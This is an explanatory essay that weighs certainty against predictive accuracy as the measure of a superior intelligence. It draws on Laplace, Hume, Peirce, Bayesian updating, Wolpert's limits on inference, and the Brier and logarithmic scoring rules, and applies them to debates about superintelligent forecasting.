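# Certain knowledge or predictive accuracy as the standard for superior intelligence

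## What are the two standards, and where does the dispute come from?

People can judge how well a mind understands the world by its certainty or by its predictive accuracy. Under the first standard, the better mind is the one that knows things with certainty, and a perfect mind would be omniscient, certain of every truth, including every truth about the future. Under the second, the better mind is the one whose uncertain forecasts are closer to what happens. The choice matters most where prediction is hard, as with the weather and the economy. Nobody will ever be superior there by the standard of certainty, but somebody might be by the standard of accuracy, depending on how much forecasts can still improve. The question is old, but people now argue about it mostly in relation to artificial intelligence. Some researchers expect a superintelligence, a hypothetical mind that far surpasses the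 best humans in nearly all cognitive tasks, while others doubt that any mind could forecast some parts of the world much better than people already do.

### Laplace's intellect

Both standards appear within a few pages of each other in *A Philosophical Essay on Probabilities* (1814, English translation 1902), a book by the French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace that grew out of a lecture he gave in 1795. Laplace asks the reader to imagine an intelligence that knows, at a single instant, every force at work in nature and the position of everything in it, and that can analyse it all. For such an intelligence "nothing would be uncertain", and it would see the future as plainly as the past. Later writers named it Laplace's demon.

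Laplace introduces the other standard two pages later. He writes that a molecule of air follows a path as regular as a planet's, and that "the only difference between them is that which comes from our ignorance". A mind with incomplete knowledge can use probability to measure how far what it does know supports one outcome over another.

Many readers remember Laplace's demon but forget the rest of what he wrote. The philosopher Robert Bishop, in *Determinism and Indeterminism*, says that the main aim of the famous passage was to contrast probability with certainty. The physicist Jean Bricmont makes the same point in *Science of Chaos or Chaos in Science?* by asking why else Laplace would have put his determinism in a book on probabilities. Neil Lawrence, a machine-learning researcher, goes further in *Laplace's Gremlin and Irreducibility* (2026) and calls the demon a straw man. That seems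 too strong, because Laplace did think the world was the kind that such an intellect could understand, and he held that intellect up as the ideal towards which science moves.

Laplace gave the ideal of certainty its best-known form, but he ranked actual minds by their progress towards it, not by whether they reached it. He says that the human mind tends towards the vast intelligence but "will always remain infinitely removed" from it, and that this tendency makes humans superior to animals. He also says that progress in the same direction distinguishes one nation or age from another.

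Laplace's main example was a comet that terrified Europe in 1456, when people took comets as signs of heaven's anger. Edmond Halley later recognised it as the comet of 1531, 1607 and 1682, and predicted it would return at the end of 1758 or the beginning of 1759. Alexis Clairaut then calculated how Jupiter and Saturn would disturb its path, and put its closest approach to the sun near the start of April 1759. Laplace reports that observation confirmed this, though the comet passed closest to the sun on 13 March. Clairaut's forecast was one of the most admired of the age, and the error of some weeks has not hurt his reputation for intelligence.

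To avoid such errors, a predictor would need the three abilities that Frigg, Bradley and colleagues (2014) attribute to the demon in *Laplace's Demon and the Adventures of His Apprentices*: he can compute anything arbitrarily fast, he knows the true law by which the system changes, and he can observe its exact starting state. Lawrence makes the same division into compute, laws and data. The data alone would be very hard to gather. Carl Hoefer, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Determinism*, imagines a woman who stays outdoors a little longer one evening because a bright star has caught her eye. If no influence travels faster than light, predicting this with certainty a month ahead would require knowing the state of everything within a light-month of her.

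### Credence, knowledge and chance

A credence is a degree of belief, written as a number between 0 and 1. Someone with a credence of 0.7 that it will rain tomorrow thinks rain is more likely than not, but should not be very surprised by a dry day. Certainty is a credence of 1 that no possible evidence would lower. Laplace also gave certainty the value 1, though he allowed that someone who has a rigorous proof may be in an essentially different state of mind from someone who still sees a small source of error.

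Knowledge is harder to define because the word is used in two senses. In everyday speech, knowing something doesn't require certainty. A woman knows that her train leaves at nine if it does leave at nine and she has read the timetable properly, even though an announcement at the station could have made her doubt it. In philosophy and theology, "know" has often meant something far stricter. Much of the trouble in the argument below comes from switching between the two senses.

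A prediction is a claim about an outcome that the forecaster has not yet observed. It can name one outcome, as Clairaut's did, or give a probability to each. The right probabilities depend on what the forecaster knows, as Laplace shows with three urns. One urn holds only black balls and the other two hold only white ones, and somebody is about to draw from urn C. A person who doesn't know which urn is which should give black a probability of 1/3. Someone who has learned that urn A is white should say 1/2, and someone who has learned that both A and B are white can be sure of black. All three reason correctly about the same ball, but they have different information sets, meaning what each has been able to observe.

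The uncertainty about the urns is ignorance, and Laplace thought all uncertainty was of this kind because he was a determinist. Hoefer defines determinism as the view that the way things are at one time, together with the laws of nature, fixes everything that happens afterwards. Bishop compares a deterministic world to a film that shows the same pictures every time it starts from the same frame.

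Marij van Strien argues in *On the origins and foundations of Laplacian determinism* (2014) that Laplace based his determinism on the old philosophical principle that nothing happens without a sufficient reason. He could not have derived it from mechanics, because the theorem he needed, about when an equation of motion has only one solution, came later. Some forces also allow more than one solution. Bishop mentions a force law, consistent with Newton's laws, under which a particle can stay still for any length of time and then spontaneously start to move.

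Uncertainty can also come from chance in the world itself. On the orthodox reading of quantum mechanics, two systems in exactly the same state can give different results when measured, so no further information about the present would tell an observer which result to expect. Whether nature is really like this remains open. Louis de Broglie and David Bohm pioneered "pilot-wave" theories, in which a wave guides each particle along a definite path. Bishop points out that these theories are deterministic and still agree with experiment. A forecaster who says "30%" may not be able to tell whether her uncertainty comes from ignorance or chance, but better instruments can reduce only the ignorance.

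Hoefer warns against equating determinism with predictability. He says the two have no logical connection for humans and other finite forecasters. A future may be fixed even if nobody can work it out, and a world with chance in it can be very predictable in places. For example, physicists can predict quite precisely how much of a gram of radium will remain in a hundred years, although nobody can predict when a given atom will decay.

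Frigg and colleagues describe a character who meets the standard of predictive accuracy but not that of certain knowledge. She is the demon's senior apprentice, who shares his knowledge of the laws and his computing power and lacks only his perfect observations. The demon asks her to predict the density of fish in a pond, which changes each week by a rule that soon turns tiny initial differences into large ones. She cannot say what the density will be in eight weeks, so she takes 1,024 starting values that fit her rough measurement, runs each forward under the true rule, divides the range of possible densities into 32 bins, and reports the share of runs that end in each bin. Nobody with the same measurement could give more informative probabilities.

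The apprentice fails the standard of certainty, just as a guessing child would, but her predictive accuracy is at the forecasting ceiling, the best expected score any forecaster could reach on the question with the same information. Frigg and colleagues add in a note that if the universe contains real chance, the demon himself would issue perfect probability forecasts. Even he would then not know how everything turns out, so no one would meet the standard of certainty.

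### The argument

The case against a far superior forecaster is short enough to set out in full.

1. An intelligence far superior to ours would have to know how things will turn out.
2. Nobody can know this of the weather or the economy.
3. So no intelligence can be far superior to ours in those domains.

Premise 2 is plausible if "know" means "know with certainty". Laplace himself gives a reason to accept it for human affairs. In what he calls the moral sciences, each inference follows from the previous one only with some probability, so the chance of error grows with the length of the chain and eventually exceeds the chance of truth. In his example of testimony, a report passes through twenty witnesses, each with a 9/10 probability of transmitting it correctly, and the probability that it arrives intact is below 1/8. An economic forecast that depends on twenty independent events, each with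 a 9/10 probability of going as expected, is no more likely to hold.

The problem begins with premise 1, which states the standard of certainty as though it were a fact about intelligence. Suppose rain falls on 20 days out of 100. One forecaster says "20%" every morning. Another says "80%" on 20 mornings and "5%" on the other 80, and it rains on 16 of the "80%" days and 4 of the "5%" days. Neither forecaster ever knows whether it will rain, but anyone planning a harvest would pay much more for the second one's advice, and would be right to say that she understands the weather better. Premise 1 rules out that judgment because it distinguishes only between those who know and those who do not, which puts both forecasters in the same group.

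Eliezer Yudkowsky, a theorist of advanced AI, offers a standard that does not require certain knowledge. In Arbital's *Epistemic and instrumental efficiency*, he calls a mind "efficient" relative to you if you cannot predict the direction of its errors. Such a mind may still not know the exact number of hydrogen atoms in a star.

A defender of the argument could switch to the everyday sense of "know", in which a good forecast counts as knowledge. Premise 1 then becomes reasonable, but premise 2 becomes false, at least for tomorrow's weather, which forecasters get right often enough for airlines and farmers to rely on them. The argument works only if "know" means the same thing in both premises, and the only meaning that makes premise 2 true makes premise 1 an assumption that nobody has to accept.

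The argument has a second gap, in the step to the conclusion. Because nobody can be certain of next month's rain, every forecaster falls short of perfection, but some could still fall short by much more than others. Reaching the conclusion by way of accuracy requires the further assumption that the best human forecasts are already nearly as accurate as forecasts can be, and neither premise 1 nor premise 2 bears on that.

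The claim that a superintelligence would not be omniscient is easy to confuse with the claim that it would have little headroom above humans. In *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience*, an essay for the research group AI Impacts, Heninger and Johnson (2023) start from Laplace's intellect and argue from chaos theory that some tasks have a "low ceiling" even for a mind of unlimited cognitive power, while many others leave ample headroom above humans. A commenter on the essay's thread on the LessWrong forum objected that a lack of omniscience is different from a lack of headroom. AI Impacts concedes something similar on its wiki, saying that one such argument implies a smaller gap in skill than one might expect but does not show that the gap is close to zero.

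Some versions of the argument do not require certainty. Kaj Sotala, in *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?*, finds one in earlier writing by Anderson and by Lawrence. In this version, extra intelligence brings little benefit past a certain point, because a mind in an unpredictable environment needs exponentially more resources to weigh a growing number of possibilities. This is a better argument than the numbered one, since diminishing returns are compatible with any standard of superiority. Sotala replies that the existence of limits does not mean humans are anywhere near them. His logic is right, because steeply rising resource demands make each further gain harder but do not determine how many gains remain.

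The forum post *Chaos Alone is No Bar to Superintelligence* makes the same point with a different argument. If the unpredictability of chaotic systems ruled out a mind that plans much better than humans do, the same reasoning would also rule out human planning, which plainly exists. To avoid this, anyone defending the chaos argument has to say that humans have already found nearly all the regularity there is to find, and has to support that claim without ruling out the further human progress that most people expect. In 1456 a learned person might have said that comets were beyond prediction, but astronomers learned to predict them about three centuries later. That doesn't show that next year's inflation is predictable too. The post gives a reason not to assume that little regularity is left, but no measure of how much there is.

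Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor defend the missing premise in an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute. They argue that people who forecast geopolitical events such as elections are already essentially as accurate as chance allows, and they predict that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained humans at this task.

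## Can any reasoner have certain knowledge of the world?

The argument's second premise is that nobody can be certain how the weather or the economy will turn out. Many philosophers accept this about matters of fact in general. Some of their reasons concern human weaknesses, such as bad memory, but others apply to any mind that learns about the world by observing part of it, however fast or well informed.

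### From Descartes to Peirce

René Descartes set an extremely high standard for certainty. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Certainty* (2008), he wanted to establish something in the sciences that was "stable and likely to last". He tried to doubt everything, even supposing that a powerful deceiver was feeding him false beliefs, but he could not doubt that he was thinking and therefore existed. To build the rest of science on that belief, he relied on a God who does not deceive and so would not have given people minds that err even when they perceive something clearly and distinctly. Descartes thought that an atheist could be certain of a simple mathematical truth while attending to it, but could come to doubt it once her attention moved elsewhere. He thought that only someone who knew God was no deceiver could keep her certainty and build a science on it. The encyclopedia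 entry calls certainty of this lasting, systematic kind admirable but probably unattainable.

Even if Descartes was right that he could be certain of his own existence, that certainty doesn't help with forecasting something like tomorrow's rain. For ordinary life, Descartes settled for what he called moral certainty, which means being sure enough to act on a belief even though it could conceivably be false.

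Feeling certain is also different from having grounds for certainty. Andrew Moon, in *Certainty*, separates psychological certainty from epistemic certainty with the example of Fred, who is sure that all vaccines are dangerous. Fred can be sure of this without any good evidence. He would rank high if people ranked minds by psychological certainty, so anyone who defends certainty as a standard of intelligence must mean epistemic certainty, in which a belief has the best standing any belief could have.

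John Locke thought that people have very little certainty of this kind. In *An essay concerning human understanding*, he writes that God has given them certain knowledge of a few things, and only "the twilight" of probability for most of their concerns. A man who refused to eat until he had a demonstration that the food would nourish him would have to sit still and die. Where people lack certain knowledge, they use judgment, presuming something to be so without perceiving that it is. Like Laplace, though, Locke took greater certainty to be the mark of a higher mind. He thought that the little certain knowledge people have was probably a taste of what "intellectual creatures are capable of", meant to make them want a better state.

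David Hume pointed out in *An Enquiry Concerning Human Understanding* (1748) that Locke's division between demonstration and probability makes it only probable that the sun will rise tomorrow. To stay closer to ordinary speech, Hume added a class of "proofs" between the two, meaning arguments from experience that leave no room for doubt.

Yet Hume also gave the best-known argument that Locke's cautious eater would never get his demonstration. In the example given in Leah Henderson's *The Problem of Induction*, bread of a certain appearance has nourished people so far, which seems to justify expecting the next similar piece to do the same. That inference assumes that unobserved cases resemble observed ones. *The Problem of Induction* (2006), the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry that Henderson's replaced, explains why this assumption is so hard to support. Deduction can't prove it,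 because deduction proves only necessary truths and the assumption might have been false. Nobody can defend it by its past success either, since inferring future success from past success already relies on it.

A much faster mind with many more observations would face the same difficulty, because it would still have to infer what the next loaf will be like from the loaves it had examined. For present purposes, though, Hume's argument is too strong. Someone who accepts it in full is no more justified in a credence of 0.99 than in certainty. But every forecaster assumes that some of the world's regularities will continue, and if that assumption is false, they will all fail together. So Hume's argument counts against certainty but gives no reason to prefer one forecaster to another.

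The American philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce gave the general doctrine its name, fallibilism. In *Fallibilism, Continuity, and Evolution*, he describes all reasoning about the world as a kind of sampling, in which people judge a whole collection by the part they have seen. The rest may be completely different, so they can never be absolutely certain that their conclusions are even approximately true.

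Peirce then rejects revelation and direct experience as sources of certainty. Nobody can be sure that a supposed revelation is inspired or that people have copied it correctly, and at least one printed Bible left the "not" out of a commandment. Direct experience contains no error, but only because it affirms nothing. By the time someone examines an experience and draws a conclusion from it, the experience is over and she has to trust her memory.

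Peirce applied fallibilism only to questions of fact, and thought it gave people little reason to worry. He liked the phrase "as certain as that the sun will rise tomorrow" for its moderation, because he thought the sunrise was infinitely far from certain. He said people should not bet on any truth of science at odds of more than about a million million to one.

### How much evidence would certainty take?

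Bayesian reasoning, in which a person revises her credences as evidence comes in, gives a way to see what odds like Peirce's amount to. It is easiest to follow in odds. A credence of 0.5 is odds of 1 to 1, and a credence of 0.9 is odds of 9 to 1. When she makes an observation, she updates by a single multiplication:

new odds = old odds × (probability of the observation if the hypothesis is true ÷ probability of the observation if it is false)

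Suppose a reasoner starts with even odds on a hypothesis, and each observation, regardless of what she has seen before, is ten times as likely if the hypothesis is true as if it is false.

| Observations | Odds in favour | Credence |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 to 1 | 0.5 |
| 1 | 10 to 1 | about 0.91 |
| 2 | 100 to 1 | about 0.99 |
| 6 | 1,000,000 to 1 | about 0.999999 |
| 12 | 1,000,000,000,000 to 1 | about 0.999999999999 |

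Six observations bring her to odds of a million to one, and twelve bring her to Peirce's limit. No finite number of observations brings her to a credence of 1, because that would take infinite odds. Six observations that favour the opposite hypothesis just as strongly would take her from a million to one back to even odds.

In *0 And 1 Are Not Probabilities*, Yudkowsky measures credence in decibels, where each tenfold increase in the odds adds ten. The distance between two credences on this scale is the amount of evidence needed to get from one to the other. Moving from 0.502 to 0.503 takes about a fiftieth of a decibel, while moving from 0.9999 to 0.99999 takes ten decibels, though the second change looks much smaller when written as a probability. A credence of 1 is infinitely far from any lower credence, so no finite amount of evidence is enough to get there.

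In practice people stop well short of Peirce's limit, because their observations share sources of error. Suppose all six observations come from one instrument, which has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being stuck on the favourable reading. A working instrument always gives that reading if the hypothesis is true, and gives it one time in ten if the hypothesis is false. Six favourable readings now support odds of only about 1,000 to 1, because a stuck instrument would produce them too. A thousand more readings from the same instrument would barely improve those odds, so using a second instrument would help more.

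The statistician Dennis Lindley argued that nobody should start with a credence of 0 or 1 in anything except a truth or falsehood of logic. He called this Cromwell's rule, after Oliver Cromwell, who in 1650 begged the Church of Scotland to "think it possible that you may be mistaken". Lindley's example was the possibility that the moon is made of green cheese. Someone who gives this a one-in-a-million chance can change her mind if astronauts return with cheese, but no evidence can raise a credence of zero, because updating multiplies the starting credence and zero times any number is zero.

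Yudkowsky drops the exception for logic and proposes that 0 and 1 are not probabilities, just as infinity is not a number one can reach by counting. This is sound advice about matters of fact, but it causes a problem in mathematics, where the probabilities of all possible outcomes must add up to 1. Yudkowsky admits that theorists would need to rederive the results that depend on this. He replies that even a die might land on its edge, so no list of outcomes is ever complete. But a mathematician can complete the list by adding "anything else", which brings the total to 1.

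Certainty requires more than a credence of 1, because a claim held with a credence of 1 can still be false. If a forecaster spreads her credence smoothly over every possible temperature for noon tomorrow, she gives each exact value a probability of zero. She therefore has a credence of 1 that the temperature will not be exactly the value it turns out to have.

The Bayesian method itself has a deeper difficulty. Under its ordinary rule for learning, called conditioning, a person who learns that E is true sets her new credence in any claim to her old credence in that claim given E. Her new credence in E itself is therefore 1. Even if she followed Cromwell's rule at the start, conditioning on her first observation violates the spirit of that rule, and no further conditioning on evidence she thought possible will make her doubt the observation again.

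Richard Jeffrey argued in *The Logic of Decision* (1965) that an experience can change a person's credences without making her certain of anything. In his example, someone looks at a piece of cloth by candlelight. Before looking, she gives 0.30 to green, 0.30 to blue and 0.40 to violet. Afterwards she gives 0.70, 0.25 and 0.05. To update her credence in any other claim by Jeffrey's rule, she keeps her old credence in that claim given each colour, then averages these using her new colour credences as weights. If she thinks a green or blue cloth has a 0.4 chance of selling tomorrow and a violet one a 0.8 chance, her credence in a sale falls from 0.56 to 0.42. If she sees the cloth in daylight the next morning and it is plainly violet, she can revise all of these credences again.

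Jeffrey's rule doesn't explain why the candlelight should have moved her to 0.70 rather than 0.60, so it applies only after the hardest part of the learning is done. A critic can object that she must at least be certain how the cloth looked to her. Peirce's remark about direct experience is a fair reply, because a report of how something looked is already a judgment, and she may misdescribe or misremember how it looked. Even if she were certain how the cloth looked, she could still be uncertain of its colour.

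### Can someone know without being certain?

The philosopher Timothy Williamson offers the best defence of giving evidence a probability of 1. In *Knowledge and Its Limits* (2000), he argues that a person's evidence is everything she knows and nothing else. Since the probability of any claim given itself is 1, everything she knows has a probability of 1 on her evidence.

Williamson's view avoids a regress that troubles other accounts. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that if a belief is certain because of its grounds, those grounds must be certain too, and so must whatever supports them. Some philosophers try to stop the regress with beliefs that have a probability of 1 on their own, but it is hard to see how any belief could. Williamson can stop it at ordinary knowledge. His view also fits the way forecasters work. A meteorologist who has read the barometer properly takes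 the pressure as given and works out what it implies for tomorrow's weather. She could hardly start if she first had to estimate the probability that she had really seen a barometer.

Williamson's probability of 1 is not certainty, however, because later evidence can lower it. Suppose a woman watches a friend put one red ball and one black ball into an empty bag. She knows the bag contains a black ball, so on Williamson's view that claim has a probability of 1 on her evidence. The friend then draws a ball twenty times, replacing it each time, and every draw is red. With one ball of each colour, this would happen about once in a million attempts, and she would reasonably begin to wonder whether she had seen a black ball. She then no longer knows that the bag contains one, and that claim is no longer part of her evidence. Williamson welcomes this result, since he doubts that any claim about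 the world could stay certain for all people at all times.

Other philosophers hold that people can know things that are less than certain. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes one version of this view, on which a person can know something even though her grounds give it a probability below 1. For instance, if a method has produced true beliefs 90% of the time, the next belief it produces may count as knowledge. Contextualists hold that the standard for calling a claim "certain" varies with the situation, so a claim might count as certain in a conversation about lunch but not in a murder trial. On this view certainty is common, but the encyclopedia compares it to Descartes's moral certainty, which is good enough for most purposes but not immune to doubt.

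None of this makes certainty a good measure of intelligence. Knowing more than other people is one way to be superior, and on Williamson's view it also means having more evidence. But a count of known facts omits the credences people form about what they don't know. The two rain forecasters from the earlier example can differ in those credences even if they know the same facts about this morning's sky.

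Counting known facts can also give someone credit for a less probable belief and none for a more probable one. Most philosophers think that someone who holds one ticket in a lottery of ten million does not know that it will lose. She may well know from a timetable that her train leaves at nine, even though timetables are wrong far more often than one time in ten million.

Certainty saves work because someone with certain premises can reason from them without keeping track of the risk in each one. People treat many uncertain things as certain, and they are usually right to. For example, a man walking home in no hurry can assume that his path is as good as any other without estimating the chance that he is wrong. Saving work is a reason to ignore doubts too small to be worth calculating, but a more capable mind could calculate more easily and would have less need to ignore them.

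### Logic and mathematics

The standard of certainty looks most reasonable in mathematics. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy contrasts "It rains in Paris", which might have been false even if it is true, with "All bachelors are unmarried", which logic alone guarantees. Lindley exempted such truths from Cromwell's rule. Peirce said that fallibilism takes no position on whether people can have sure knowledge of the creations of their own minds, and he counted the number system among these.

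The exception for logic covers far more than people know. Under the usual axioms of probability, a rational person gives credence 1 to every logical truth and to everything that follows from what she is already certain of, however long the proof. Philosophers call this assumption logical omniscience. A sensible person who has to bet on a digit of pi that no one has computed gives each of the ten possible digits a credence of 1/10. The axioms make her credences incoherent, because the definition of pi settles the digit, and she should have given 1 to the right digit and 0 to the others. The statistician Leonard Savage observed in 1967 that such a person could obey the theory only by computing the digit, even if the computation cost more than the prize.

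That same year, Ian Hacking objected that a theory with this assumption cannot describe how real people should reason. People learn by thinking as well as by observing. Someone who works through a calculation can reach a different and better credence without learning anything new about the world. Hacking proposed a more realistic theory in which what counts as possible for a person depends on what they know, so a contradiction nobody has noticed can still count as possible.

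Logical omniscience is a particularly bad assumption for comparing intelligence, because it removes most of what people mean by the word. Two reasoners who have made the same observations and see every consequence of them can still differ in their starting assumptions, but neither can be quicker or deeper than the other. Real mathematicians differ enormously, including in how many theorems they prove and how often their unproved conjectures turn out to be true.

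To be certain of a necessary truth, a person needs good grounds for believing it. Someone who correctly guesses that a distant digit of pi is 7 has a belief that could not have been false, since the digit could not have been anything else, but that does not make him certain. For a long proof, the grounds include the attention and memory of whoever checked it. In 1879 Alfred Kempe published a proof that four colours are enough to colour any map so that neighbouring regions differ. Mathematicians accepted it for eleven years, until Percy Heawood found the mistake.

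The theorem was still true, and in 2005 Georges Gonthier and Benjamin Werner completed a proof of it that a computer program called Coq checked step by step. Coq accepts a proof only if every line follows from earlier lines by fixed rules. The part of the program that does the checking is small enough for experts to examine closely, so a gap like Kempe's has almost no chance of getting through. It is reasonable to call the theorem proved, without qualification.

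Still, some possible evidence would lower this credence. The checking program could have a bug, the hardware could fail, or the axioms might turn out to contradict one another. A more ordinary risk is that the formal statement differs slightly from the intended claim, a difference the program cannot detect. Peirce raised a doubt that applies even without a computer. He said that about one person in twenty can be hypnotized deeply enough to take nonsense for unquestionable truth. He therefore thought that no one in his audience should risk a whole fortune to win one cent by betting that twice two is four, because someone who kept making such bets would lose one before making very many millions of them.

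The more serious limitation for a forecaster is that proofs depend on premises. Peirce says that if there are two people in a room and each has two eyes, then there are four eyes in the room, and he regards this as a statement about the number system. Whether there are two people in the room is a matter of fact, which somebody has to check by looking. Similarly, a machine-checked proof can establish that a program correctly solves a set of equations for the atmosphere, but not that the atmosphere obeys those equations or that this morning's thermometer readings were accurate.

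### A predictor inside the world

The physicist David Wolpert proves in *Physical limits of inference* (2007) that even a reasoner with perfect instruments and unlimited computing power could not answer every question about a universe that contains it.

Wolpert considers all the possible histories of a universe. He defines a device as anything in that universe with a setup, which includes whatever information and program someone has given it, and a yes-or-no conclusion. A device infers a quantity if, for each question of the form "does the quantity have this value?", some setup guarantees a correct answer. The definition covers a scientist who predicts the future with a computer, observes the present, or consults records of the past.

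The proof defines, for any device, a quantity that is "yes" in every history where the device concludes no, and "no" in every history where it concludes yes. Suppose the device is asked whether this quantity is "yes". If it concludes yes, the right answer is no, and vice versa. The device is therefore wrong under every setup, even one that contains the correct answer.

The question can be about the future state of the world and not openly mention the device. In Wolpert's illustration, a computer in a deterministic universe gives its answer at noon. From all the possible noon states in which the display reads "yes", we can use the laws of physics to work out the set of states that would follow by evening. If we ask the computer whether the universe will be outside that set in the evening, its answer must be wrong.

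The result does not depend on chaos or quantum chance. In a later paper, *Constraints on physical reality arising from a formalization of knowledge* (2017), Wolpert adds that the limits would hold even in a finite, classical universe, and for agents that could compute more than any ordinary computer and send signals faster than light. In the earlier paper, he also proves that two devices cannot both infer each other if the setup of one never restricts the setup of the other. Another version of this result covers devices that are right only some of the time, measuring accuracy on a scale where 1 means always right and 0 means no better than a coin toss. If each device has two possible setups, and all four combinations are equally likely, the product of the two devices' accuracies in predicting each other is at most 1/4, so if one predicts the other perfectly, the other's accuracy is at most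 1/4.

So omniscience is impossible for anything inside the universe, and better technology would not change that. Laplace's intellect could avoid this limit only by observing the universe from outside. But Wolpert says that the result contradicts Laplace only "in a limited sense", and that the limits are often irrelevant in practice because people usually want answers to particular questions. He proves that for any single quantity, some possible device infers it. The question a device cannot answer correctly is one that refers to its own answer. Next month's rainfall in Kansas is not usually a question of that kind, so the theorem does not limit how accurate weather forecasts can be.

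### Uncertain does not mean equally uncertain

Even if no opinion about the world is certain, some are less certain than others. The LessWrong wiki's entry on the *Fallacy of Gray*, edited by JenniferRM, Mayer, Vladimir_Nesov and others, describes the mistake of believing that "because nothing is certain, everything is equally uncertain". Yudkowsky, who named the fallacy, compares it to noticing that nothing is pure white or pure black and deciding that all greys are the same shade. People make this mistake when they say "there's still a chance" about a lottery ticket, or when they dismiss a forecaster with a good record because she admits that she could be wrong.

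The odds used above show the mistake. A hypothesis at 2 to 1 and a hypothesis at a million to one are both uncertain, but getting from the first to the second takes nearly six more ten-to-one observations. Both are infinitely far from certainty, so their distance from certainty can't be used to compare them.

In *The Relativity of Wrong*, Asimov (1989) responds to a student of English literature who had written to him that people in every century thought they understood the universe and were always wrong, so modern knowledge must be wrong too. Asimov compares three models of the Earth's shape. The surface of a flat Earth would curve by 0 inches per mile, and that of a sphere 25,000 miles around would curve by about 8 inches per mile. The real Earth is an oblate spheroid, which bulges at the equator, and Asimov puts its curvature at between 7.973 and 8.027 inches per mile, depending on the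 place.

The flat Earth and the sphere are both wrong, but the flat-Earth figure is off by about 8 inches per mile and the sphere's by at most 0.027 inches, roughly 300 times less. The spheroid is not exactly right either. In 1958, measurements from the satellite Vanguard I showed that the bulge is slightly larger south of the equator, a correction of millionths of an inch per mile. Nobody in this history knew the exact shape, but each new description was much closer than the last. The improvements were also useful in practice, since a sailor can work out where he is in the middle of an ocean if he treats the Earth as a sphere, but not if he treats it as flat.

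Asimov could rank these theories because surveyors and satellites later measured the Earth's curvature. A forecast of a 70% chance of rain is harder to check, because the next day will be either wet or dry, and neither result shows whether 70% was the right probability.

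## How can uncertain forecasts be ranked by accuracy?

A hundred days of weather can show whose probabilities came closer to what happened, although a single day cannot test a probability. Suppose it rains on 30 days out of 100, and three people forecast rain every morning. Anna knows only the climate, so she always says 30%. Ben can read the clouds. He says 80% on 30 mornings, and it rains on 24 of those days. On the other 70 mornings he says 6/70, or about 9%, and it rains on 6 of those days. Clara sees the same clouds as Ben but thinks a forecaster should give a definite answer, so she says 100% when he says 80% and 0% when he says 9%.

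Ben and Clara both leaned the right way on 88 days, so counting right and wrong calls would rank them equally. To tell them apart, the scoring has to use the probabilities they gave.

### The Brier and logarithmic scores

Meteorologists had argued for half a century about how to grade forecasts before Glenn Brier of the US Weather Bureau proposed what is now called the Brier score in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability* (1950). He complained that existing scoring systems gave forecasters a reason to "hedge", meaning to forecast something other than what they expected in order to score better.

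To compute his score, write the forecast as a number between 0 and 1, and the outcome as 1 for rain and 0 for no rain. The penalty for one day is

(forecast − outcome)²

and the Brier score is the average penalty over all the days. Lower is better, and 0 is perfect. When Ben says 80%, he pays 0.04 if it rains and 0.64 if it doesn't. Brier himself also added the matching penalty for "no rain", which doubles every score of this kind. In his paper a constant forecast of 30%, with three wet days in ten, scores 0.42, where most later writers would put 0.21.

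The statistician I. J. Good proposed the logarithmic score in 1952. Its penalty is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to what happened. Ben's 80% forecast of rain gets a penalty of 0.22 on a wet day and 1.61 on a dry one. The penalty has no upper limit and is infinite when a forecaster gives 0% to something that then happens.

| | Brier score | Logarithmic score |
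|---|---|---|
| Anna | 0.210 | 0.611 |
| Ben | 0.103 | 0.355 |
| Clara | 0.120 | infinite |

### Why honest forecasts score best

Both rules are strictly proper, which means that a forecaster gets her best expected score only by stating her real credence.

For the Brier score the proof takes a line. Suppose her credence in rain is p and she reports r. She expects the penalty (1 − r)² with probability p and r² with probability 1 − p, so her expected penalty is

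p(1 − r)² + (1 − p)r² = (r − p)² + p(1 − p).

She cannot control the last term. The term before it is zero if she reports p and positive otherwise.

Under the logarithmic score, her expected penalty is −p ln r − (1 − p) ln(1 − r). Its slope in r is (r − p) / (r(1 − r)), which is negative when r is below p and positive when r is above it. The expected penalty is therefore lowest at r = p.

Some scoring rules that look just as sensible are improper. If the penalty were the distance between forecast and outcome, rather than its square, someone with a credence of 0.8 would expect a penalty of 0.32 for saying 80% but only 0.20 for saying 100%. Under this rule she should always exaggerate, and Clara would beat Ben with a penalty of 0.12 to his 0.21. Someone who admires certainty might ask why we shouldn't score forecasts this way.

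The best way to rank forecasts is by the results of acting on them. Suppose a farmer will lose hay worth £100 if it rains and he hasn't covered it. If covering costs £5, it is worth doing whenever the chance of rain is above 5%. If he follows Ben, he covers the hay every day and pays £500 over the hundred days. If he follows Clara, he pays £150 to cover it on 30 days and loses £600 of hay on six others, for a total of £750. If covering costs £90, he never covers the hay when following Ben and loses £3,000, while following Clara costs him £3,300. At moderate prices he does the same thing whichever forecaster he follows, and at no price does he do better with Clara.

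Foster and Hart (2026) point out in *Proper Calibeating* that any decision under uncertainty can be turned into a proper scoring rule. Someone chooses the action that would be best if the forecast were right, and the resulting loss is the forecaster's penalty. The case for proper rules therefore doesn't depend on a preference for modest forecasts.

### Calibration, resolution and false certainty

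In 1973 the meteorologist Allan Murphy split the Brier score into three parts, and the algebra above is enough to see how. Take all the days on which a forecaster said r, and suppose it rained on a fraction q of them. Her average penalty on those days is (r − q)² + q(1 − q). The average of the first term over all days is her calibration error, the gap between what she said and how often it rained when she said it. The second term measures how mixed the days in the group were. If b is the fraction of all days that were wet, its average over the groups equals b(1 − b) minus the average of (q − b)². This gives

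Brier score = calibration error − resolution + base-rate uncertainty.

Resolution is the average of (q − b)² and is large when a forecaster sorts the days into groups with very different frequencies of rain. Base-rate uncertainty, b(1 − b), is the same for everyone who forecasts the same days.

| | Calibration error | Resolution | Base-rate uncertainty | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | 0 | 0 | 0.210 | 0.210 |
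| Ben | 0 | 0.107 | 0.210 | 0.103 |
| Clara | 0.017 | 0.107 | 0.210 | 0.120 |

Clara sorts the days exactly as Ben does, so she has the same resolution and knows as much about the weather. She is less accurate only because she claims more than she knows, and anyone with imperfect information who claims certainty will lose accuracy in the same way.

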